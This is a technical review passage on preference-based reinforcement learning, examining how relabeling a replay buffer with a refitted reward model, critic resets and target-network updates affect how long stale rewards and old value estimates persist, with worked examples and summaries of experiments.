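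*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* provides evidence that methods with a learned dynamics model need much less interaction with the environment than methods without one. These methods can also generate varied clips for people to compare without having a robot perform them. But the study concerns efficiency and safety, and does not isolate the effect of the old learned value.

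Training history can also harm a dynamics model. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) found in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* that resetting the agent's networks made performance worse in model-based reinforcement learning, whereas resetting the dynamics model improved it. Although a dynamics model contains no rewards, it learns mostly from behaviour that earlier rewards encouraged, so its predictions may be poor for the behaviour that people now prefer.

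### When a reset is worth the cost

A critic learns much that remains true after a refit, such as which movements make a robot fall. It may also have nearly correct values for behaviour whose reward hardly changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the general difficulty of deciding which old weights and data an agent should preserve when it has to update after a change.

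The usual reply is that the buffer preserves the knowledge. Nikishin and colleagues tested this by training SAC with nine updates per step until it had clearly failed, then giving its buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the stored experience was good enough to learn from. They also found that periodically emptying the buffer was very harmful. With relabeling, a new critic can also learn the current reward from the buffer, which makes a reset more attractive in preference-based learning than in an environment whose reward changes unobserved.

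This reply has limits, because the new critic still needs many updates and can learn only about behaviour that the buffer contains. Less drastic methods may also keep a network adaptable. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 50 methods for preserving a network's ability to learn and concluded that general regularisation often outperforms methods designed specifically for this purpose. Besides early overfitting, the survey covers problems such as growing weights and units that stop responding to their input.

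One definition of plasticity loss compares the error of a previously trained network with that of a new network after both train on the same task. After relabeling, a program could apply this test by training a copy of the old critic and a new critic on the same buffer for the same number of updates, then keeping whichever better predicts returns under the current reward. A less drastic option is to reset one critic at a time, as *Augmented Bayesian Policy Search* does with its worst-performing critic.

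In PEBBLE, the case for a reset is strongest at the first feedback session. Until then, the critic has been trained only on the novelty bonus, so its values don't reflect the task. Relabeling replaces the bonus in the buffer, but the critic still assigns high values to unfamiliar states. Resetting it at this point would discard no knowledge of what people want. By later sessions, the critic has been trained on rewards from a model that was already partly right, so a reset would discard some useful learning and remove less error.

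PEBBLE's six-step procedure includes no reset at either point, and the instructions Lee and colleagues published with their code list no setting for resetting the critic. The code may still do so, so anyone using PEBBLE to measure the effect of relabeling should check whether it replaces the critic after the exploration phase. If it does, the agent starts the task without the old values from that phase, and the experiment measures the combined effect of relabeling and the reset.

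## How much of the improvement comes from relabeling

PEBBLE outperforms Preference PPO, but this doesn't show how much relabeling contributes, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues' ablation is better evidence, but hardly anyone has repeated it.

### PEBBLE's ablation

Lee and colleagues did the ablation on Quadruped-walk, using ten runs and 1,400 comparisons from the scripted teacher. They started with SAC trained on the learned reward, then added relabeling and the exploration phase in turn.

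Relabeling improved performance markedly, and adding the exploration phase made the agent learn faster and reach higher final returns. Lee and colleagues conclude that relabeling makes the agent robust to changes in its reward model and that the exploration phase produces a better learned reward. They consider the combination crucial to PEBBLE's success. They report returns only as learning curves, so the size of each gain is hard to state precisely.

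The experiment is good evidence that relabeling helped on Quadruped-walk, but it may help more there than on other tasks. PEBBLE uses 20 feedback sessions on this task, so feedback ends after about 400,000 steps. If the buffer holds a million transitions, an agent that never relabels still has 400,000 old labels after a million steps, or 40% of the buffer. With 10 sessions, as on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, the share would be 20%. Lee and colleagues did not run the ablation on the robot-arm tasks, where the reward model can be refit every 2,400 steps. Stale labels might do more or less harm on those tasks, depending on how much each refit changes the reward.

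The benefit of relabeling may also depend on the amount of feedback. Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition varied across refits on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. They compared PEBBLE's usual reward model with one also trained to predict what follows an action. The extra training helped most when there were few comparisons, and they think steadier rewards are part of the reason. When the two agents performed more similarly, their rewards also varied by similar amounts. The benefit of relabeling could therefore be quite different with 100 comparisons than with 1,400, the largest budget Lee and colleagues used on this task.

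### Outdated preferences and placeholder rewards

An agent that has the exploration phase but no relabeling keeps wrong rewards from two sources, earlier reward models and the novelty bonus, which doesn't measure progress on the task. Suppose exploration lasts 10,000 steps and the agent collects another 20,000 before the second feedback session. A third of its buffer is then still labeled with the novelty bonus. If this agent does badly, the cause could be the novelty bonus, the outdated preferences or both. A fairer test would relabel the buffer once, after the first session, and never again. Any remaining gap between that agent and full PEBBLE would come from outdated preferences.

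The agents without an exploration phase avoid this problem, so comparing plain SAC to SAC with relabeling gives a cleaner measure of relabeling's effect. But this comparison doesn't show whether relabeling helps as much in the complete method. If exploration makes the early reward models more accurate, keeping their labels may do less harm.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to a reward written in advance. With the prewritten part set to zero, the method initially trailed PEBBLE on a robot-arm task, which the paper attributes to the lack of an exploration phase. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that exploration itself helps, but it is not evidence about relabeling.

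Placeholder rewards also occur outside PEBBLE. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* first trains its traffic controller on an arbitrary proxy reward while filling a small buffer, then collects preferences about that experience. Such a method needs to relabel at least once to replace the proxy rewards, whether or not relabeling later helps with outdated preferences.

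### Ablations in later papers

Later papers have mostly adopted relabeling without testing it again. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) describes relabeling as the step that stabilises PEBBLE, but its component analysis on Walker-walk tests only the two techniques it adds to PEBBLE, automatic preference labels and cropped clips. The results show how much can depend on the reward model when the buffer is handled the same way. On the robot-arm task Window Open, SURF used 400 comparisons to match SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

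Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a second test. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), uses 50,000 transitions from a random policy and works as follows:

1. The program gives every one of these transitions a reward of zero, the lowest the task allows.
2. It trains the reward model to predict those zeros, so that the model starts out rating poor behaviour low.
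3. It puts the same transitions in the replay buffer and trains the agent briefly, which produces new behaviour for the teacher to judge.
4. Ordinary learning from feedback follows. After each refit, the program relabels the whole buffer, including the random transitions.

In one experiment on Walker-walk, Muslimani and Taylor left the rewards of the random transitions at zero throughout training, and performance was worse. They plot this result but don't give numbers. For scale, the full method reached an average final return of 931, and the same algorithm without the random transitions reached 363. The teacher in this experiment rated single clips with a number instead of comparing pairs.

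Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the error in the zeros persists unless relabeling corrects it. But they show that a random policy's true rewards on this task are close to zero, so the zeros were nearly right. Two other explanations seem possible. The zeros may hide small differences between poor movements, such as lying still and almost standing up, that an unskilled agent could learn from. They may also conflict with the rewards that the current model gives to similar steps elsewhere in the buffer. In any case, the experiment concerns placeholder rewards on a limited set of random transitions, which make up a tenth of the buffer once the agent has collected 450,000 transitions of its own.

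A new label is only as good as the reward model that produces it, and in another of Muslimani and Taylor's experiments, the random data helped only when the reward model was also trained on them. They put the zero-labeled transitions in the buffer without training the reward model on them, then continued with standard PEBBLE. The final return on Walker-walk was 104, with a 95% confidence interval of ±46. PEBBLE without any random data reached 174 ± 100, and SDP with PEBBLE reached 490 ± 50, each with 100 comparisons.

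### What other buffers would have shown

PEBBLE's ablation compares training on the same experience with old labels and with new ones. A program could also remove stale labels by discarding old transitions, without relabeling anything. The table compares five options at one moment in training, when the agent has acted for 220,000 steps, the reward model was last refit at 200,000 steps, and the next refit is about to begin. The small buffer holds 50,000 transitions, and the recency-weighted option draws half of each batch from the latest 10,000 steps and half from the whole buffer.

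| Buffer | Transitions available | Share of sampled labels from the current reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, old labels kept | 220,000 | 9% |
| Small buffer | 50,000 | 40% |
| Recency-weighted | 220,000 | 55% |
| Emptied at each session | 20,000 | 100% |
| Everything, relabeled | 220,000 | 100% |

An emptied buffer and a relabeled one both contain only current labels, so comparing them would measure how much the old experience helps. If they performed alike, relabeling would help only by removing outdated labels, which deleting the data also does. If the relabeled buffer did much better, the benefit would come from keeping the old experience. Testing a small buffer, which holds only recent experience, would show whether most of that benefit comes from the last few sessions.

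Existing results suggest that emptying the buffer would hurt performance. Nikishin and colleagues found it very harmful under a fixed reward. The effect of a smaller buffer is harder to predict. Steinparz and colleagues got DQN to recover from a reversed reward with a smaller buffer, but only when they also restarted exploration.

*Policy as Data* (2026) trains a policy on labels that estimate how good each action is, and keeps the most recent labels in a buffer without recomputing them. The paper varied the size of this buffer. The smallest held 1,024 labels, about one round's worth, so nearly all of them were current. Over ten seeds, that setting did not have the best average return on any of five simulated robot tasks. Larger buffers helped substantially on HalfCheetah and moderately on Walker2d, but on the other three tasks size made little difference above the smallest setting. The paper's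 explanation is that averaging over recent labels reduces noise, while very old labels are misleading.

The program introduces random error each time it computes one of those labels, whereas a fitted reward model always gives the same reward for the same state and action. But each refit has some random error, for example from the order of the training batches. A critic that trains on labels from several recent reward models averages over some of that error. So slightly old labels might help, and a buffer relabeled only every second session might perform as well as PEBBLE's.

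Nobody seems to have run the full comparison. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews methods that change an extra reward during training, found no controlled study that isolates the trade-offs in how a replay buffer stores rewards. The theory is also incomplete. Keddouri and colleagues saw their agents collapse when stale labels and a fast-changing reward occurred together. They describe bounding the critic's target error in terms of the buffer's age as an open problem.

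### Variance and bias in skill learning

The most explicit analysis of why relabeling might help comes from a neighbouring field. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, study agents that practise a range of skills without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random direction z, and the agent tries to move that way in an abstract space. A network φ places each state at a point in that space, and the reward for a step is

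r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is large when the step moves far in the direction z. The buffer stores z with the episode. But φ keeps training, so an episode that once moved in the direction z may later appear to move in another. The stored z is then stale, much like a reward from an old reward model.

Relabeling replaces z with the direction in which the episode moves according to the current φ. This direction is d/‖d‖, where d is the total movement from the first state to the last.

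Suppose two stored episodes start and end in the same states, so the current φ gives both the same movement, d = (3, 4). The program recorded one with z = (1, 0) and the other with z = (0, 1). Training φ involves increasing d · z, which is 3 for the first episode and 4 for the second. After relabeling, both episodes have z = (0.6, 0.8), and d · z is 5 for both.

More generally, if the old labels for given start and end states vary with covariance matrix Σ, then

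Var(d · z) = dᵀΣd

and after relabeling this variance is zero, because φ and the two states fully determine the label. The updates still vary with which episodes the program happens to draw, but they no longer vary with the accidents of old labels.

In the example, relabeling also raised the average of d · z from 3.5 to 5, and this change is the bias. It arises because φ trains on labels that φ itself produced, which reinforces the directions it already assigns. In the extreme case, φ could map all states into a narrow region where every episode gets nearly the same label and fits it well. Park, Oh and colleagues add a term that keeps the labels spread out, and compute the labels with a slowly changing copy of φ. They conclude that relabeling can make training more stable when label noise is the main problem and the bias stays under control, but they do not claim that the whole procedure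 converges.

In their ablation with a four-legged body, the agent without relabeling failed to learn meaningful skills efficiently. In a humanoid test, other methods became unstable when they made more updates per environment step, while theirs improved. That comparison doesn't isolate relabeling, because their method also changes the policy's observations. Still, stale labels might do more harm to an agent that draws each one more often than PEBBLE does, since PEBBLE makes only one update per step.

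### What carries over to a fixed reward model

The argument about variance also applies to preference-based learning. If the buffer holds segment B's first step with rewards of both 0.4 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, the critic can only learn the average, 0.5, and its updates vary depending on which copy SAC draws. Relabeling removes that variation. Exact repeats are rare when states and actions are continuous, but similar steps with contradictory labels have nearly the same effect.

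The bias works differently in PEBBLE, which has no loop in which φ learns from its own labels. The reward model is fixed between refits, so nothing the critic and the actor learn in the meantime can change the labels. At each refit, the reward model trains on people's comparisons, not on the rewards in the buffer.

Old preference labels also contain systematic error, which the analysis of skill learning leaves out because it treats the labels as noisy. The 0.8 on segment A's first step was wrong in the same direction as the labels that the same reward model gave to similar steps, so collecting more of them would not help. Relabeling removes this error to the extent that the new reward model is better. That improvement is least certain for old behaviour unlike the clips people have compared, because Zhu and colleagues found reward models unreliable on such behaviour.

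Some extensions of PEBBLE reintroduce a feedback loop in which the reward model trains on its own predictions. SURF uses the model's predicted preference as a label whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, which is 0.99 on most tasks. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, training on that label reinforces the mistake, and relabeling then spreads it to similar transitions throughout the buffer.

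## How long old value survives after relabeling

Relabeling does not update the critic, so its old value estimates remain until further training removes them. How long they last depends mainly on the discount factor and how fast the target network updates.

### Two loops

An agent at a junction has two actions, one leading to loop L and the other to loop R. Each loop is a single state that leads back to itself, so an agent that enters it stays there. At first, every step in L earns a reward of 1 and every step in R earns 0. With γ = 0.9, L is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and R is worth 0. The step from the junction earns nothing, so the action leading to L is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the critic has learned all these values exactly.

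People then say they prefer R. The refitted reward model gives each step in L a reward of 0 and each step in R a reward of 1, and the program relabels the whole buffer. Every label is now right, and the correct values are 0 for L and 10 for R.

Suppose the critic learns in exact sweeps, each of which recomputes every value once from the new rewards and the previous sweep's values. The first sweep changes L to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R to 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. After k sweeps, the values are

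Q_L = 10 · 0.9^k and Q_R = 10 · (1 − 0.9^k)

| Sweeps after relabeling | Loop L | Loop R | Action leading to L | Action leading to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 4.69 | 5.31 | 3.69 |
| 7 | 4.78 | 5.22 | 4.78 | 4.22 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 5.70 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 8.78 | 1.22 | 7.78 |

R overtakes L at sweep 7. The actions at the junction change rank one sweep later, because their values are computed from the loops' values in the previous sweep. Until then, an agent that picks the higher-valued action enters the loop that people have rejected, even though the buffer contains no wrong labels. If there were ten more steps between the junction and the loops, the actions would change rank at sweep 18.

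Each sweep removes a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining error, which is a tenth when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, a sweep removes only 1%, and the loops change rank at sweep 69. The loops are an extreme case because their values move by 1 / (1 − γ) times the change in reward, the most the earlier bound allows.

### The delay from the target network

SAC's target network adds a further delay, because the critic's targets would contain the target network's old values even if the critic learned instantly. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and moved the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic after every second gradient step.

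The following figures are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that the policy stays fixed, the critic fits its targets perfectly at every step, and training takes one gradient step per environment step, a ratio missing from PEBBLE's published settings. It also assumes that averaging two networks' weights averages their outputs, which is exact only for a critic that is linear in its weights.

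The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, which *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022) gives in matrix form:

Q = R + γPQ

Q lists the values of all state-action pairs, and R lists their rewards. Each row of the transition matrix P gives the probabilities of the next pair under the policy. Let ē be the error of the target network, meaning its values minus the correct values under the new reward. The critic fits R + γPQ̄, so its own error is γPē. Moving the target network 0.005 of the way towards the critic gives

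ē ← 0.995 · ē + 0.005 · 0.99 · Pē

Inside a loop, the state always leads back to itself, so Pē = ē and each update multiplies the error by 0.995 + 0.00495 = 0.99995. PEBBLE's feedback interval on locomotion tasks is 20,000 steps. The 10,000 target updates in that interval leave 61% of the error. On some robot-arm tasks, the interval is 2,400 steps, and its 1,200 updates leave 94%.

The agent at the junction switches to R once the error in the loops has halved, which takes 13,863 target updates, or about 27,700 gradient steps. Before the switch, the next feedback session arrives on the locomotion schedule, and eleven more sessions arrive on the 2,400-step schedule. If the program picks clips from recent behaviour, it uses many of the comparisons in those sessions on a loop that people have already rejected.

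The target network needs about 200 updates, or 400 gradient steps, to match one exact sweep. An interval of 20,000 steps therefore equals about 50 sweeps, and one of 2,400 steps equals about 6. In the example from the first section, the critic's estimate for a state was 40 when the correct value was 10. If that error shrank as slowly as the one in the loops, the target network's estimate would still be 28 after 20,000 steps, or 38 after 2,400.

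### Errors that fade faster

Old value lasts so long in the loops because the agent never leaves them. It fades faster when the agent moves between states the critic overvalues and states it undervalues, because the errors partly cancel in the targets.

Suppose the states fall into two regions. The old values are 10 too high in one region and 10 too low in the other, and at each step the agent crosses over with a probability of 5%. From an overvalued state, the average error at the next step is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. P has kept the pattern of the error and reduced its size to 0.9. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of P, and the factor of 0.9 is its eigenvalue, λ. Each target update multiplies this part of the error by

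1 − 0.005(1 − 0.99λ)

The error after a refit is usually a mixture of such patterns, each fading at its own rate. The eigenvalue also determines the initial size of the error. If the refit raises the reward in one region and lowers it in the other by the same amount, the correct values change by that amount divided by 1 − 0.99λ. The table applies both formulas to a reward change of 0.1.

| Average stay in a region | λ | Initial error in the values | Left after 2,400 steps | Left after 20,000 steps | Steps until half is left |
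|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 1 | 10 | 94% | 61% | 27,700 |
| 200 steps | 0.99 | 5.0 | 89% | 37% | 13,900 |
| 20 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% | 0.4% | 2,500 |
| 4 steps | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | Under 0.1% | 550 |

The largest errors are also the slowest to fade. If the agent crosses between the regions every 20 steps on average, nearly all the old value disappears within the interval between reward model updates used for locomotion tasks. A switch in preference from one gait to another is probably closer to the example with the loops, since a robot that has settled into a gait tends to keep to it. Lee and colleagues refitted the reward model every 4,800 steps on two other robot-arm tasks, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. That interval would leave 89% of the error for λ = 1 and 27% for λ = 0.9.

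### Errors that do not change the agent's choice

Every transition matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 because each of its rows adds up to 1. The corresponding eigenvector is an error of the same size in every state. No error fades more slowly, but this one doesn't change the ranking of actions. If a refit mostly shifts the zero point of the reward, most of the old value that survives is therefore harmless. The agent cannot travel between the two loops, so an error with opposite signs in them also has λ = 1, and that error does affect the ranking.

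*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) removes any uniform offset from the critic's error before measuring it. Its bound on the remaining error has separate terms for the critic's starting point and the total change in the reward. The paper studies agents that maximise their long-run average reward, where a uniform offset carries no information. In discounted learning, the offset is part of the correct value, but an agent can still ignore it when choosing between actions.

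The ranking can also stay correct when every value is wrong by the same factor. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), an agent chooses experiments that reveal causes and effects. Its rewards shrink about 500-fold between early and late training, but the better experiments still rank higher. The paper argues that a critic builds up large errors as the rewards shrink, even with frequent updates, and ACE trains the policy on comparisons between experiments instead.

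A uniform or proportional error that is harmless just after the refit can distort the ranking while the critic is correcting it. SAC trains on some states more often than on others, and the network fits some of them more easily, so the error shrinks at different rates. If the critic has removed 15 points of a 20-point overestimate in one state and only 5 points in another, the second state looks 10 points better relative to the first than it should.

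### How realistic the calculation is

Old value probably lasts longer than the table suggests, because a real critic takes time to fit its targets. PEBBLE's largest budget on the 2,400-step schedule is 10,000 comparisons, and collecting them 64 at a time takes about 375,000 steps. By then, SAC draws each stored transition only about three times on average between sessions and misses roughly 4% of them entirely.

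*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) examines how well a critic that is linear in its features follows moving targets. The gap between the critic's weights and the best weights closes faster along directions in which the features vary more. If the variance in one direction is a hundredth of that in another, the gap there takes a hundred times as long to close. Old value stored in a low-variance direction could therefore persist through many refits of the reward model.

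A higher learning rate would close the gap sooner but would also add more random error from the batches to the estimates. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) describes this tradeoff and separates the error caused by the starting point and the moving target from the error caused by noise. The calculation above leaves out the error caused by noise.

Raising the target rate would clear old value sooner after a refit, but it can also destabilize the critic. At a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the agent in the loop example would switch after about 2,800 gradient steps. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, compared target rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on a simulated hopping robot. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged similarly at all three rates, although they were more volatile at 1. When the policy was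 learning from those estimates, fast target updates made them diverge badly.

Taking more gradient steps per environment step would speed up the correction without changing the target rate. With two per step, 37% of the slowest error would remain after 20,000 environment steps, instead of 61%. But Nikishin and colleagues found that agents making many updates per step overfit more to early experience.

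Old value from successive refits can also add up. If every refit moved the correct values by the same amount in the same direction, the error remaining just before each session would level off at 1.5 times that amount on the 20,000-step schedule and 16 times on the 2,400-step schedule. Real refits are unlikely to be so regular, because the reward model should change less each time as comparisons accumulate, and some changes will reverse earlier ones.

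Once feedback ends, the reward stops changing and the remaining error keeps fading. Under the same assumptions, even the slowest-fading error falls to 5% of its size in about 120,000 steps. Feedback on Walker-walk ends after about 200,000 steps, so almost no error would be left after a million steps. Two methods could therefore reach the same final return even if one spent much of the feedback period acting on old values. The difference would appear earlier in the learning curves and in how many comparisons each method needed.

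### Values that training does not reach

The calculation assumes that training updates every state and action, but SAC trains only on those in the buffer, and the network has to generalise to the rest. If the agent has never tried an action in some state, that action's old value may fall with neighbouring values, stay the same or even rise.

Störck and colleagues recorded such a rise in a DQN agent that drives an underpowered car up a hill while the car's engine gets weaker. The reward is −1 per step, so no correct value can be above −1, but the agent's estimates around the goal became very large. They still reached about 6,000 with Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation. Replacing the network's activation function with a bounded one kept the values within the possible range. The experiment changed the physics and not the reward, but it shows that bootstrapping can enlarge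 an outdated value when the agent no longer gathers experience to correct it.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested whether an agent that observes a changed reward also adapts its behavior in states it no longer visits. The environment has two targets, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and start every training episode in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. The agent can observe the new reward but nothing outside the zone, and they evaluate it from starting points across the whole environment.

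The first test used a small grid world and three agents, each of which learned a table of rewards and transitions and used it to update one state's value at each step. Over ten runs, all three did about equally well before the reward at T1 changed, but only one switched to T2 afterwards. That agent's table predicted one step ahead, and it updated randomly chosen states. The second agent learned the same type of table but updated only the state it was in. It could learn the new reward at T1 correctly, but it failed because the values outside the zone never changed. The third agent also updated randomly chosen states, but its table predicted two steps ahead. It failed because those predictions depended on how it had behaved before the change, and it could not gather the experience to correct them outside the zone.

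The two agents with one-step tables give the clearest evidence that old value can survive a corrected reward, since they differed only in which states they updated. The agent that updated only its current state also did worse than an agent with no model, which kept walking to T1 and collecting 1 point. With values corrected in one area and outdated elsewhere, the agent with the model mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. An agent may therefore behave worse partway through a correction than it did before.

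PEBBLE draws transitions uniformly from its buffer, so it resembles the agent that succeeded, as long as the buffer still covers the relevant states. Another of Wan and colleagues' agents comes even closer to relabeling. It stores visited states without their rewards, draws them at random, and uses its current model to predict the reward and the next state before updating its values. It differs from relabeling at sampling only in that it learned the rewards by observing them and also has to predict the next state. On a car-and-hill task with γ = 0.99, it came close to the best possible return after the change, but it needed a large store. In a small one, states from the zone around T1 soon replaced all the others, so training no longer reached the rest of the environment.

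Some programs also store value estimates in the buffer, and relabeling the rewards does not correct these estimates. MuZero, which failed an earlier version of this test, uses multi-step targets that end in a value v calculated when it collected the experience. Wan and colleagues point out that MuZero takes v from the buffer instead of its current value network. Relabeling the rewards in such a buffer would leave v reflecting the old reward until the program recomputed or discarded it.

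### Tests with neural networks

Wan and colleagues ran the same test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a model of the environment from camera images. PlaNet uses the model to plan each action, while DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on experience that the model generates. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets. PlaNet trained for 300,000 steps before the change and 250,000 after it, while DreamerV2 trained for 1 million steps before and 500,000 after. They ran each setup five times.

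In one version, the buffer kept all the old experience. In the other, the researchers emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither method adapted in either version. With the old buffer, the model kept overestimating the reward at T1 because most of its training data showed the old reward. With the refilled buffer, it learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. When training later resumed across the whole environment, the agents with the old buffer still performed poorly, and DreamerV2 kept going to T1 even after much longer training.

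PlaNet plans with predicted rewards and has no critic, so old value cannot explain its failure. The main problem in both methods was inaccurate reward predictions. Relabeling would avoid the choice between stale rewards and forgetting, but the researchers did not test it.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes another solution. When a new transition arrives and the buffer already holds enough similar ones, the method deletes the oldest of these. A network trained on random movement measures similarity by the number of actions separating two states, with fewer actions meaning greater similarity. Old rewards around T1 therefore disappear soon after the change, while experience from other places stays. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the method keeps the old transitions but blanks out their rewards,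 so the model can still learn from the movement.

Over ten runs, only the agents with this buffer adapted. The table gives DreamerV2's reward predictions after the change, when the correct rewards were 1 at T1 and 2 at T2.

| Buffer | Predicted reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, deletes the oldest experience first | About 2.5 | Not the main source of error |
| Small, deletes the oldest experience first | About 1 | Forgotten |
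| Local forgetting | About 1 | Remembered |

A prediction of 2.5 is halfway between the old reward and the new one, as if the model had learned from equal numbers of both. On a small grid world, local forgetting needed about 25,600 stored transitions, compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer. The two largest ordinary buffers brought the agent close to the best return for a while, but performance fell again as they lost experience of other places. The theory in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) follows a similar principle. The learner chooses how much history to use separately for each reward and transition probability, so a change in one place does not force it to discard everything.

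DreamerV2's success with local forgetting suggests that its critic can recover once the reward predictions are right. But the agent had 1.5 million steps to adapt, 75 times as long as PEBBLE's 20,000-step locomotion interval, so its recovery is weak evidence about how much old value remains after one such interval.

How fast rewards spread through the values mattered in an earlier experiment. In *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018) trained agents in a three-dimensional maze where horizontal arms ended in a reward of 1 and vertical arms in a penalty of 1, then swapped the two after 200,000 steps. Their method, VaST, uses a neural network to turn each camera image into one of a finite set of states, and keeps a table of the rewards and transitions between those states. A separate process continually recomputes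 the values from the table, at about 6,000 updates per second, starting with those that would change most. The network never learns from rewards, so the swap does not make it out of date.

The experiment compared VaST with Neural Episodic Control, which looks up values from similar past situations, and with a version of DQN that uses prioritized replay. Each agent had a memory of either 100,000 or 500,000 transitions. VaST recovered quickly with both, while the other two adapted faster with the smaller memory. Stale rewards would produce this difference, because 100,000 steps after the swap, the smaller memory has lost all its old transitions, while two thirds of those in the larger memory are still from before the swap. The result also fits the idea that frequent recomputation removes old value quickly, although VaST differs from the other methods in too many ways to isolate that effect.

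Störck and colleagues ran the most recent test of this type in 2026. In their ChooseBox environment, an agent earns up to 10 points for picking up the right one of two boxes and loses up to 10 for picking up the wrong one. The boxes swap roles after 500,000, 1 million and 1.5 million steps, with no visible sign. Over the whole run, DQN averaged 0.7 points per episode, and adding value decay raised this to 1.6. Both used a buffer of a million transitions, so after the first swap, no more than about half of the stored transitions matched the current reward at any time. The low scores may therefore be due more to contradictory labels than to old value in the network.

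None of these experiments relabels a buffer with a reward model refitted to human preferences, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far a critic lags behind after relabeling. Measuring this lag would require no extra human feedback. After a refit, a program would freeze the reward model and the policy, train a copy of the critic on the relabeled buffer, and regularly compare the critic's estimates with the returns that the policy earns under the new reward. Subtracting the average error would remove the harmless uniform part and leave the part that can change the agent's choices. If the remaining error took much longer to halve than the 27,700 gradient steps calculated for the loops, the target network could not be the only cause of the delay. The most likely other cause would be the critic's own slow learning.
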